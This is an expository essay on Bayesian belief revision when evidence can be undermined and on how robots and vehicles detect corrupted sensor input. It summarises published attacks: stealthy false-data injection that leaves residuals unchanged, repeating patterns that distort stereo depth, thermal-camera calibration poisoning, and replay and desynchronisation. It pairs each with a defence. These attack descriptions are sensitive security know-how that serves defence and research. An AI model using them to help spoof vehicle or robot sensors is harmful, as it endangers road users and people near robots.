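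The doorway was initially as likely to be clear as blocked, so the camera's report raises the probability that it is clear from 0.5 to 0.88. A robot that assumed its camera was working would raise it slightly higher, to 0.9. The table gives the probability of each combination of doorway and camera states.

| Doorway and camera | Before the report | After "clear", as separate numbers | After "clear", with the fault variable | After a lidar then reports "blocked" |
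|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, working | 0.475 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.436 |
| Clear, broken | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Blocked, working | 0.475 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.436 |
| Blocked, broken | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.115 |

The two "after 'clear'" columns agree wherever the camera is working and differ only in how they divide the 0.05 probability that it is broken. The separate numbers divide it nine to one in favour of a clear doorway, although a broken camera's report favours neither state. The fault variable divides it evenly, so learning of the fault makes the probability of a clear doorway 0.025/0.05 = 0.5, which removes exactly what the camera's report had added.

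This calculation is ordinary conditionalization, which is also rigid. The independence proof shows only that the update preserves a statement's independence from the members of the partition, which here are the two reports the camera might have given. Neither the doorway nor the fault is a member, so the update can make one depend on the other.

Now suppose that no fault report arrives. Instead, a lidar that the robot knows to be healthy, and that errs as often as a working camera, reports "blocked". The probability that the doorway is clear becomes

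$$\frac{0.88\times0.1}{0.88\times0.1+0.12\times0.9}\approx0.45.$$

The probability of "clear" falls slightly below 0.5 because the lidar is certainly working and the camera only probably is. The disagreement is also evidence that the camera is broken. The lidar would report "blocked" 18 per cent of the time after a "clear" from a working camera, but half the time after a "clear" from a broken one. The probability that the camera is broken therefore rises from 0.05 to about 0.13. A camera fault report at this point would lower the probability of "clear" to 0.1, since the camera's reading was the only evidence for it.

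The "clear" report on its own left the fault probability at exactly 0.05 only because the robot started with even odds. When the odds are uneven, an unexpected reading is some evidence that the sensor is faulty. If the robot had started 0.8 sure that the doorway was clear, a working camera would have reported "clear" 74 per cent of the time and a broken one half the time. A report of "clear" would then lower the fault probability to about 0.03, and "blocked" would raise it to about 0.09.

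### Doubt about the report itself

All this assumes that the robot can be certain what the camera reported. If it gives that statement probability 1, conditionalizing on any later evidence the robot considers possible will leave the probability at 1. But the robot knows what the camera reported only from a log entry, which a software bug might have overwritten.

The robot can add a variable for this too. Suppose it gives probability 0.01 to a bug that replaces log entries at random, with "clear" and "blocked" equally likely. On finding the entry "clear", it should be 0.995 sure that the camera reported "clear" and about 0.876 sure that the doorway is clear. If it then learns that the bug is present, both probabilities fall to 0.5. But the robot is now certain that the log contains the entry "clear", and another fault could undermine that.

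Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, argues that updating on how things appear, rather than on how they are, only moves the problem. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red and cautiously updates only on the statement that it appears red. This protects her if she later finds that the room has trick lighting. But then she learns that a rogue neuroscientist may have given her a drug that makes her an unreliable judge of how things appear to her. She could retreat again, to the statement that the cube appears to appear red, but Gallow can describe evidence that would undermine that update too.

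Gallow does not insist that such defeaters exist at every level. Some philosophers think that nothing can undermine our most basic beliefs, and for them updating on appearances solves the puzzle. Gallow claims only that wherever evidence can undermine the statement someone updates on, neither ordinary conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule, applied directly to that statement, prepares them for it. A robot's designers decide which of its beliefs to treat as basic, so they can stop adding variables once the remaining faults are rare enough to ignore. But if one of the ignored faults occurs and someone reports it, the robot has no way to use the report.

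### Putting the fault into the input

Several philosophers reply that Jeffrey's rule is sound and that Weisberg applied it to the wrong partition. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, presents the puzzle as a set of requirements that cannot all hold. Sophia starts with a credence of 0.1 that a sock is red. She looks at it, and Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" and "not red", raises her credence to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red, so her credence should return to 0.1. But the lighting was irrelevant to the sock's colour at the start, so the rule leaves her credence at 0.9.

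Huber gives up the demand that Sophia return to 0.1. If the only effect of looking was to change the probabilities of "red" and "not red", Sophia has learned nothing about why they changed. Her beliefs allow that the change came from testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. In the story she used her eyes, but the model doesn't include that, so news about the lighting gives her no reason to revise. Similarly, if a robot stores only the number 0.9, a report that its camera is broken gives it no more reason to change the number than a report about its microphone would.

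This seems right about the agent Huber describes, but that agent is unusual. An ordinary person who looks at a sock knows that she is looking. To represent an ordinary person, Huber says, we must either drop the assumption that the lighting was irrelevant at the start or include the lighting in the partition alongside the colour. If we include it, she must settle her new probability for each combination of lighting and colour before she can apply Jeffrey's rule.

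Miller defends the same repair in more detail. He calls a change of belief endogenous if an update rule produces it and exogenous if it comes from outside the rule, as the first effect of an experience always does. Bayesians can conditionalize only on statements, not on experiences, so they all need some exogenous step. When an experience affects several statements at once, Jeffrey's procedure was already to build the partition from every combination of those statements and their negations. Miller proposes including the possible defeaters among those statements. In the doorway example, the input would be the four probabilities in the fault-variable column of the table. These already include the dependence between fault and doorway, so the rule doesn't have to create it.

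Including the fault's overall probability is not enough. Miller gives the example of an experience that makes someone 0.7 sure that a ball is red and 0.9 sure that it is spherical. The probability that it is both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, so the two figures do not determine how likely the ball is to be red if it is spherical. Likewise, if "clear" has probability 0.88 and "broken" has probability 0.05, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.05. Treating them as independent gives 0.044, but the correct value is 0.025, which cannot be derived from those two probabilities alone.

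Weisberg anticipated this reply and objected that the partitions become enormous. Each possible defeater doubles the number of combinations, so ten defeaters and the state of the doorway give 2,048. His more serious objection is that someone has to work out the probability of each combination from the experience and background knowledge about lighting or cameras, which he expected the update rule to do.

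Miller grants that his proposal makes the Bayesian theory explain less. He answers that the theory never explained how experience produces its inputs, and that it needs to be supplemented elsewhere too. For example, the rules of probability alone don't explain why observing many green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" better than a rival hypothesis that the unexamined ones are blue. Bayesians have to rule out the rival through their choice of starting probabilities. The comparison is fair, but it mostly shows that the theory has other gaps too.

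Weisberg's complaint has little force for the doorway robot, because the sensor model supplies the four probabilities. But a robot with a sensor model can conditionalize on the sensor's report, so it does not need Jeffrey's rule. The rule matters when there is no separate report to conditionalize on, as when a neural network turns an image directly into "clear, 0.9". The complaint is serious in that case, because the output does not determine how to divide the 0.9 between the possibility that the camera is working and the possibility that it is broken.

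Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also holds that the rule permits undermining. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* agrees that Weisberg's example does not show that the rule is useless, but argues that two other problems become more pressing once background information is taken into account. One is that the order of experiences can affect the final probability. If one experience sets the probability of "clear" to 0.88 and the next sets it to 0.3, the robot ends at 0.3, but in the opposite order it ends at 0.88.

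The other problem is where the inputs should come from. The 0.88 at the doorway combines the camera's contribution with the robot's starting probability of 0.5. A robot that started at 0.2 should reach only about 0.65 after the same report. The camera's contribution is the ratio 0.88 to 0.12, which multiplies the odds by about 7.3 in either case. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a rule that takes a parameter of this kind as its input, meant to capture the force of an experience apart from what the person believed beforehand.

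### Gallow's conditional evidence

Gallow changes the update rule instead. On his account, an experience need not deliver a plain piece of evidence. It can deliver evidence with a condition attached. Sabeen's experience gives her the evidence that the cube is red if the lighting is normal, and no evidence about its colour if the lighting is a trick. Write $t_i$ for each background theory and $e_i$ for what she has learned if that theory is true. His rule, holistic conditionalization, is

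$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid t_i\,\&\,e_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(t_i).$$

Suppose Sabeen starts out 0.9 sure that the lighting is normal and 0.5 sure that the cube is red rather than green. After looking, she should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 sure it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, she goes back to 0.5. At the doorway, if the robot learns the camera's report when the camera works and nothing when it doesn't, the rule gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88, as before.

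This is different from learning the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That statement rules out only the combination of normal lighting and a green cube, so everything else becomes more likely, including trick lighting, which rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. But Sabeen had no reason to think that the trick light favoured red over green, so an ordinary-looking red cube shouldn't make her suspicious. Gallow shows that a bookmaker could exploit her if she updated this way, because her confidence in normal lighting would drop from 9/10 to 9/11 whichever colour she saw. The bookmaker could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 after she sees the cube, making $9.

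However, the basic rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the robot's camera can fail only by sticking at "clear". A report of "clear" should then raise the probability of a fault from 0.05 to about 0.095, since a stuck camera always gives that report and a working one gives it only half the time. Gallow's basic rule leaves it at 0.05. His fuller version also updates the probabilities of the theories on whatever evidence they have in common, so a theory gains probability if it predicted that evidence better than the alternatives did. On both theories about the camera, the evidence includes the fact that it reported "clear", so the fuller rule gives the right answer.

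The order of updates can also affect the result. Gallow avoids this by returning to the starting probabilities each time and applying the rule to all the evidence collected so far. A robot that does this has to store all its evidence, not just its latest estimate.

Gallow's rules probably can't do anything that Jeffrey's rule can't. Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* both show that Gallow's rules are instances of Jeffrey's, applied to combinations of theory and evidence. But Gallow's rules have one advantage, which the latter paper acknowledges. Jeffrey's rule requires the user to supply a probability for each combination, whereas Gallow's rules derive those probabilities from the starting beliefs and the list of combinations.

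### Beliefs about where a belief came from

Huber's diagnosis suggests another reply, close to Sturgeon's view that undercutting works through a belief about the source of one's belief. The robot could store the higher-order statement "my 0.9 came from the camera". A report of a camera fault would then bear on the doorway because it bears on the recorded source of the 0.9.

This supplies the information that Sophia lacked, and a system could use it without keeping any images or reports. But it requires the robot to represent its own beliefs as well as the doorway, and it fails if the robot recorded the wrong source. The robot also can't calculate its new belief from the statement alone, because the statement leaves out the 0.5 that the robot started from. And the robot has to assign a probability to the statement about the source, so new evidence can undermine that statement too.

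### Trusting a sense by default

Every version of the fault-variable calculation starts with a 0.95 probability that the camera works, which raises the question of what justifies that number. Philosophers ask the same question about trust in the human senses. Inferentialists hold that seeing a red ball on the grass justifies you in believing the ball is there only if you already have reason to think such experiences are usually accurate. The philosopher Jim Pryor defends the opposite view, dogmatism, which holds that the experience justifies the belief even if you have no prior reason to trust your eyes. On this view, evidence that your eyes are failing can still undermine that justification.

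Dogmatism explains how anyone can start forming justified beliefs from perception, since it is hard to see where the inferentialist's prior reasons would come from without already using the senses. Critics of dogmatism think it makes knowledge too easy to acquire, including knowledge that one's own senses are reliable.

There is also a Bayesian objection, which Roger White has pressed. In the doorway example, let $M$ be the statement that the camera reports "clear" although the doorway is blocked. Before the report, its probability is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. $M$ could be true only if the camera reported "clear", so learning that it did raises $M$ to 0.12. The report is evidence *for* the hypothesis that the report is misleading. And since $M$ is false whenever the doorway is clear,

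$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{clear})\le P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }M)\le P_{\text{old}}(\text{not }M)=0.94.$$

The robot can't end up more confident that the doorway is clear than it already was that $M$ was false. In the philosophical version, $M$ is the hypothesis that you are a handless brain in a vat having experiences of hands. If looking at your hands makes you nearly certain that you have them, you must have been nearly certain beforehand that $M$ was false. That earlier confidence looks like the prior reason to reject $M$ that dogmatists say you don't need.

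Miller's *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* describes two existing answers. Brian Weatherson revises the Bayesian theory. Others accept the inequality but follow Nicholas Silins in denying that it counts against dogmatism, because something can be a precondition for a justified belief without being what justifies it.

Miller's own answer is that the objection assumes the inferentialist's account of what we learn from experience, on which a person updates only on "I have an experience as of hands". A dogmatist thinks that the experience also directly justifies "I have hands", and should therefore update on that too. Suppose that the robot's percept directly raises the probability of "clear" to 0.95. The probability of $M$ then can't exceed 0.05, so it has fallen from 0.06, and the limit of 0.94 no longer applies. White points out that an experience surely also justifies the belief that one is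 having it. Miller agrees, but replies that the limit holds only for someone who updates on that belief alone.

Bayesian updating can represent such a perception, but it requires Jeffrey's rule. Under ordinary conditionalization, the person would have to become certain that she has hands, and later evidence could no longer undermine this. Miller therefore has her stop just short of certainty. But Weisberg's puzzle then arises again. If the percept changes only the probabilities of "clear" and "blocked", the robot's probability for "clear" stays at 0.95 when it learns that the camera is broken. The robot has to include the possible fault in its input, for example by giving 0.925 to "clear, working" and 0.025 to each of the other three combinations. Learning of the fault then returns the probability of "clear" to 0.5, as it should.

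Miller argues only that the Bayesian rules permit such numbers. He doesn't say how an experience determines them. For the doorway camera, 0.95 would be a mistake, because 12 per cent of its "clear" reports come from blocked doorways. The robot should use a sensor model once it has one, and accept White's limit.

Dogmatism is more relevant to the 0.05 that went into the model. If the designers took that figure from the failure records of similar cameras, the robot's trust in its camera rests on evidence, as the inferentialist requires. If they had no records and assumed that a new camera would probably work, the robot trusts it by default. White's inequality holds in both cases. It shows that the probability of misleading reports must be low before the first reading, but it doesn't settle whether that low probability has to be based on evidence.

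## Detecting that an input is corrupted

In the doorway examples so far, the robot received a fault report about its camera. Most faults occur without a report, and a faulty reading can look normal. To detect corruption, a system has to compare the reading with something else, such as its own prediction, another sensor's reading, a physical limit or a cryptographic signature. Each comparison misses some kinds of corruption.

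### The residual test

The Kalman filter, a form of the Bayes filter for continuous quantities whose errors follow a bell curve, provides a widely used test. Suppose a robot uses a rangefinder to track its distance from a wall. It predicts from its last estimate and its own movement that the next reading will be 10.0 metres. The actual reading is 10.9 metres, so the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 0.9 metres.

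Whether that is a lot depends on how much the residual normally varies. The prediction is uncertain, with a variance of 0.018 square metres, and the rangefinder's noise has a variance of 0.072. These errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. For any number of readings, the residual $r$ and its expected variance $S$ are

$$r=z-H\hat{x},\qquad S=HPH^{\top}+R.$$

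Here $z$ is the reading, $\hat{x}$ is the predicted state and $P$ is the variance of that prediction. The matrix $H$ converts a state into the readings it should produce, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. For a single distance, $H$ is 1.

The test squares the residual and divides by the expected variance:

$$q=\frac{r^2}{S}=\frac{0.9^2}{0.09}=9.0.$$

If the model is right, $q$ follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The score stays below 6.63 in 99 per cent of cases, so a score of 9.0 raises an alarm. A healthy rangefinder would produce a score that high about once in 370 readings. When the filter tests several readings together, the score becomes $r^{\top}S^{-1}r$ and the threshold rises, to 11.34 for three readings.

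The alarm means only that the reading was unlikely if every part of the model was correct. The rangefinder may be faulty, but it is also possible that the robot's wheels slipped, someone opened a door in the wall, or the engineers set the noise variance too low. If the true variance of the residual were 0.18 instead of 0.09, a working rangefinder would set off the alarm in about 7 per cent of readings instead of 1 per cent.

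The test also misses many faults. If a fault suddenly added 0.3 metres to the rangefinder's output, the first faulty reading would have only about a 6 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Even a sudden error of 0.9 metres would go undetected a third of the time, because noise in the other direction can partly cancel it.

### Slow drift and cumulative tests

An error that grows slowly is harder to catch because the filter's predictions shift with it. When the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading, and the next prediction starts from the new estimate. In this example the fraction is 0.018/0.09 = 0.2, so accepting the reading of 10.9 metres would have moved the estimate to 10.18.

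Suppose the robot stands still and its rangefinder drifts upwards by 3 centimetres per reading. The estimate lags further behind the readings until the residual averages 15 centimetres. The filter then moves its estimate by 0.2 × 15 = 3 centimetres per reading, which matches the drift, so the residual stops growing however far the rangefinder drifts. An average residual of 15 centimetres is half a standard deviation, which raises the alarm rate from 1 in 100 readings to about 1 in 50, a change nobody would notice over a few seconds.

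The drift does leave a sign, though. When the model is right, successive residuals are independent and average zero, so positive and negative ones tend to cancel. Under drift they lean the same way. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

$$g_t=\max\!\left(0,\;g_{t-1}+\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{S}}-k\right).$$

The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is wrong, and the test raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$. A second sum with the sign reversed detects downward drift. With $k=0.25$ and $h=8$, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, which is better than the single test. Once the drift levels off, each reading adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, and the alarm comes about 40 readings after the drift began.

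By then the estimate is about a metre wrong. A slower drift causes a larger error if no other channel contradicts it. If the drift is ten times slower, the average residual is ten times smaller, and distinguishing it from noise takes about a hundred times as many readings. So even with a retuned test, the estimate is about ten times further off when the alarm comes.

### Injected errors that leave the residual unchanged

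Some errors leave no sign in the residuals at all. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed this in 2009 for the systems that estimate the state of an electric power grid from many meters. Their proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the readings depend on the state through $z=Hx+e$, where $e$ is noise, and the system estimates the state by least squares:

$$\hat{x}=(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}z.$$

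An attacker adds an error of the form $a=Hc$, which is exactly the change in the readings that a real change of $c$ in the state would produce. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}'=(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}(z+Hc)=\hat{x}+c,$$

and the new residual is

$$z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate has moved by $c$, but the residual has not changed. This also holds if the system weights some readings more than others.

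For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor 20 metres long, with a rangefinder pointing at each end, and the readings are 8 and 12 metres. If only the first reading changes, to 9, the two add up to 21, so something is wrong. If the readings change to 9 and 11, they still add up to 20, and the robot estimates that it has moved one metre along the corridor.

Any test that uses only these residuals will raise an alarm exactly as often with the attack as without it, so neither an alarm nor the lack of one should change the robot's estimate of the probability that it is under attack. Lowering the alarm threshold adds false alarms without making the attack easier to detect.

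The result makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows $H$ and can alter every reading the shift would affect. If the attacker cannot alter some channels, the false shift must leave their readings unchanged. If those channels determine the state by themselves, only $c=0$ does this, so the attack is impossible. A Kalman filter also compares each reading with a prediction from earlier ones, so a sudden jump of one metre would usually exceed the single-reading threshold. The attacker would have to introduce the shift gradually, as with the drifting rangefinder.

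### Agreement between sensors

The corridor robot would be safer with another channel that fails for different reasons. Aircraft designers use the same idea. *Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2026), a preprint on robots that cross doorways, cites the triple redundancy of the Boeing 777's primary flight computers. If only two channels are available and they disagree, the robot needs further evidence to identify the faulty one.

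Agreement tests have to allow for the noise of both sensors. If two rangefinders each have a noise variance of 0.072, their difference has a variance of 0.144. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they can disagree by up to 0.98 metres without raising an alarm. The doorway sensors are even noisier. A working camera and a working lidar disagree 18 per cent of the time, so one disagreement raised the probability of a broken camera only from 0.05 to 0.13.

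A more serious limit is that two sensors rarely measure the same thing. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If a false lidar object lies in the same direction as something the camera sees, the image is hardly evidence against it. In terms of the proof above, a change in distance along the camera's line of sight barely changes its reading, so an attacker doesn't need to tamper with the camera.

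Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that keeps false lidar data consistent with the camera. The attack compromised six perception architectures, some using lidar alone and some fusing it with a camera, and evaded three defences designed to catch false lidar data. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites other work in which physical objects caused consistent errors in both camera and lidar, and concludes that adding sensors does not fully remove the opportunity for attack. Agreement between sensors is strong evidence against an accidental fault in one of them, but its strength as evidence against an attack depends on which false readings the other sensor could contradict.

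### Physical plausibility

A system can also check whether a reading is physically possible. A parked car does not move 12 metres between two video frames, and a room does not warm by 40 degrees in a second. These checks need little computation and no second sensor, but they miss corrupted readings that are physically possible, such as those from a camera stuck at "clear".

Strict limits on which readings count as plausible are also dangerous. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van appears suddenly at close range, and a car that rejected every sudden close obstacle would reject a correct detection of her. Designers therefore have to set limits loose enough to accept real emergencies, and false readings that resemble an emergency can then be accepted too.

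*AD2*, a paper on self-driving systems that turn camera images into driving decisions, examines a learned version of the plausibility check. It tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, against three kinds of corruption: blur caused by sound waves, distortion from electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. Driving scores fell by up to 99 per cent. Its proposed detector checks for inconsistencies across space and time in the images from several cameras. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the detector caught attacks better than existing methods and with less computation.

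A false reading can also be consistent over time. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern shifts the position at which a vehicle's perception system places an object. As the vehicle moves and its viewing angle changes, the error grows from frame to frame in a way that looks like real movement. The tracking software accepts this movement and passes it to the prediction and planning software. In the study's tests, vehicles abandoned overtaking manoeuvres and braked hard unnecessarily. Checking for sudden jumps would not help much, because each frame is consistent with the one before.

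### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A 2026 study of stereo cameras shows how a sensor can be wrong about distance while all its parts are working. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a distance in pixels called the disparity. The depth is then

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $d$ is the disparity.

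The hard part of stereo matching is finding the same point in both images. On a fence with identical slats, the software can match a slat in the left image with its neighbour in the right one. For a stereo camera with focal length $f=700$ pixels and baseline $B=0.12$ metres, a fence 12 metres away has a correct disparity of 7 pixels. If the slats repeat every 3 pixels, matching a neighbouring slat gives a disparity of 4 or 10 pixels, which puts the fence at 21 or 8.4 metres.

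In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control the estimated depth of a real obstacle. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate images. They tested two common matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that fuses stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

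In a real driving test, a false pattern lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. In CARLA simulations, the attack was also feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h. A vehicle could guard against this by ignoring obstacles until it had seen them for more than half a second, but at 40 km/h it would travel 5.6 metres in that time.

These errors also happen naturally, without an attacker, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the work and is quoted in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they do, the camera's readings are corrupted, but it has no broken part for a self-test to find.

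The existing defences that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tried were ineffective. Their own defence detects and suppresses false depths as they arise, using the similarity scores that stereo software calculates when it compares possible matches. An ordinary surface usually has one match that scores far above the rest, while a repeating pattern can have several with nearly equal scores. With traditional algorithms, according to the University of Florida, the software detects a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong depth. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models themselves. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

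This is better evidence than a strange-looking result because it concerns how the system arrived at the depth, and it resembles an undercutting defeater for the measured distance. The defence's practical value will depend on how often it suppresses correct depths, since roads have many fences, railings and brick walls.

Patterns that do not repeat can also mislead stereo cameras. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai et al. (2026) optimised a pattern to blend an object into its surroundings, and it caused stereo models to estimate the wrong depth. A defence that checks only for repetition might miss it.

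### Thermal cameras and false obstacles

Corruption can also outlast its cause. Self-driving vehicles use thermal cameras to find people and animals in darkness and fog. In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues examined three such cameras (the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130). They found three weaknesses in how the cameras turn heat into images.

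One is in contrast adjustment. A very hot object can compress the rest of the image into a narrow range of brightness, so a nearby pedestrian fades into the background. On a standard set of driving images, this cut the accuracy of pedestrian detection by up to 50 per cent. Accuracy also fell by 45 per cent in two models that fuse thermal and ordinary images. In road tests at 40 km/h, all three detection programs missed the pedestrian every time with the Boson camera, and 43 to 78 per cent of the time with the XK-C130.

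Calibration is another weakness. The sensitivity of each pixel drifts with temperature, so the camera recalculates a correction for every pixel, usually every two to five minutes. The method relies on the scene changing, so it treats a reading that stays too high as an error in the pixel. If a hot object stays in one place for long enough, the camera builds the object's shape into its corrections. The shape then appears in later images as a false obstacle, and can still appear minutes after the heat source has gone. In road tests at 40 km/h, detection programs registered these false obstacles in at least 92 per cent of cases with the T2S, 84 per cent with the XK-C130 and 55 per cent with the Boson.

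While the heat source is present, the image shows a real hot object. The false obstacle appears after the interference has ended, so a system that investigates only the moment when an alarm sounds would miss the cause.

The remaining weakness is a reflection inside the lens, which creates a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture.

The researchers' defence against false calibration works much like a cumulative test. For each pixel, it counts how many frames in a row the average correction has risen. Once the count passes a set limit, the defence stops updating that pixel until the correction falls again. In a test with the Boson camera, this suppressed the false shape. To check that the defence did not erase real people, the researchers had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes. The pedestrian's small movements kept resetting the count, so the defence paused updates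 for only 3.6 seconds, and a detection program still found the pedestrian with 92 per cent confidence.

The defence for contrast adjustment excludes the sharp spikes that a very hot object adds to the distribution of pixel brightness. It reduced the loss of accuracy from 50 to 4 per cent, and the program detected 96 to 100 per cent of pedestrians at distances from 20 to 5 metres. The defence against ghosts finds regions too hot to be people and dims the point opposite. This removed every ghost in the tests, but it might also dim a real pedestrian standing at that point.

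These are good results, but each defence was tested against the attack it was designed to stop, and a more careful attacker might stay below its limits. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested heat sources between half a metre and five metres from the camera, in controlled outdoor settings. They also explain that checking against other sensors cannot fully replace these defences, because lidar loses range and accuracy in fog and rain, the conditions that make thermal cameras attractive, and radar lacks the necessary detail.

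### Authenticated signals

Sometimes the sender can prove that a signal is genuine. This is useful in satellite navigation, where receivers depend on weak, distant signals that a nearby attacker can imitate. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, adds a digital signature to its open signal through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025.

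According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), manufacturers have since built the service into several professional receivers. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, a device that records driving times. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* reports that the service covers close to 100 per cent of the world and that many existing receivers need only a software update to use it.

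OSNMA authenticates the navigation data, which include the satellite's position and the time. But a receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and OSNMA doesn't authenticate that measurement. If an attacker records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it one microsecond late, the signature can still be valid, but the apparent distance grows by 300 metres.

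Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to close this gap by authenticating the distance measurement itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says that engineers began internal tests with encrypted signals on 3 December 2025 and plan to encrypt the relevant signal on all but three satellites by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the Centre still described the service as a future addition, along with authentication data for the American GPS.

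Even complete authentication would prove only who sent a signal and that nobody had altered it. The sender's clock could still be wrong, and jamming could still block the signal. A failed signature is an undercutting defeater for the receiver's calculated position. The light that enters a camera lens is unsigned. A camera can sign its images to prove that nobody changed them afterwards, but an image of misleading stripes on the back of a truck would still carry a valid signature.

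### Replayed data and test signals

Replay is a simple way to produce readings that pass most checks. An attacker records a sensor's readings during normal operation and later feeds them in place of live ones. The recording has the right amount of noise and contains nothing physically impossible. If the robot is standing in the same place as before, the recording also agrees with the robot's predictions. If the readings were signed without a time or serial number, their signatures remain valid too.

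Even a short delay can cause trouble when a system fuses several channels. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes an attack called DejaVu, which exploits the need for camera and lidar data to stay precisely synchronised. Each image or scan can be genuine, but the system combines views of different moments.

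A system can detect a replay by making a small random change to its own behaviour and checking whether the sensor reflects it. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to make the step 10 centimetres longer or shorter than planned. It then subtracts the planned distance from the distance measured by the rangefinder, and multiplies the result by +1 if it lengthened the step or −1 if it shortened it. These products average about 10 centimetres when the readings are live, but about zero when they are replayed, because a recording reflects old coin tosses or none.

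A single step is useless for this purpose because rangefinder noise gives the difference between two readings a standard deviation of about 38 centimetres. Averaging over 100 steps reduces that to about 4 centimetres, and averaging over 400 reduces it to about 2. A larger random change would require fewer steps, but the robot would walk less smoothly.

The test assumes that the attacker can't learn the coin tosses in time to fake the response. It also detects only readings that have replaced the live ones. If an attacker adds one metre to every live reading, or the rangefinder drifts by itself, the readings still reflect every toss and the test passes them.

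### From an alarm to the probability of a fault

When one of these tests does raise an alarm, the system still has to work out how likely a fault is. Suppose that 1 reading in 10,000 is faulty, and that a test detects 99 per cent of faulty readings and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy ones. Then

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.0098.$$

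If 100 of every million readings are faulty, a test that catches 99 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good readings will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The probability of a fault after an alarm is therefore only about 1 per cent. A sensor that reports ten times per second would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

The alarm is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 99, but those odds start very low. Its effect on the doorway belief depends on how common faults are. If cameras fail for only 1 reading in 10,000, an alarm after a "clear" report lowers the robot's probability of a clear doorway only from 0.9 to 0.896. With the fault rate of 0.05 used in the doorway example, the same alarm makes a broken camera 84 per cent likely. The calculation that gave 0.58 for the unreliable fault report then gives about 0.56.

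A persistent fault usually causes more than one alarm. If the prior probability of a fault is again 1 in 10,000, two alarms raise it to about 50 per cent and three raise it to about 99 per cent. This assumes that false alarms are independent. If the engineers set the noise variance too low, or the robot's wheels are slipping on a wet floor, either problem can cause a series of false alarms while the sensor is working properly.

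The probability of an attack is harder to estimate than that of a hardware fault. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a camera breaks, but an attacker chooses when to act and may prefer the moments when an error would do the most harm. The overall frequency of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to their probability in a particular situation.

Acting on every alarm also has drawbacks. *Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network*, which is not peer-reviewed, measured them in a simulation of a robot with 13 sonar sensors crossing a doorway. A trial failed if the robot left its path or hit a wall. In one method, the robot ignored any sensor whose readings had a probability score below a threshold. In the other, which assumes the number of faulty sensors is known, it ignored the sensors with the lowest scores. The table gives the percentage of trials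 that failed when some sensors were stuck at a fixed value.

| Stuck sensors | No detection | Threshold | Lowest score | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 44.2 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 67.4 | 49.4 | 35.4 | 7.0 |

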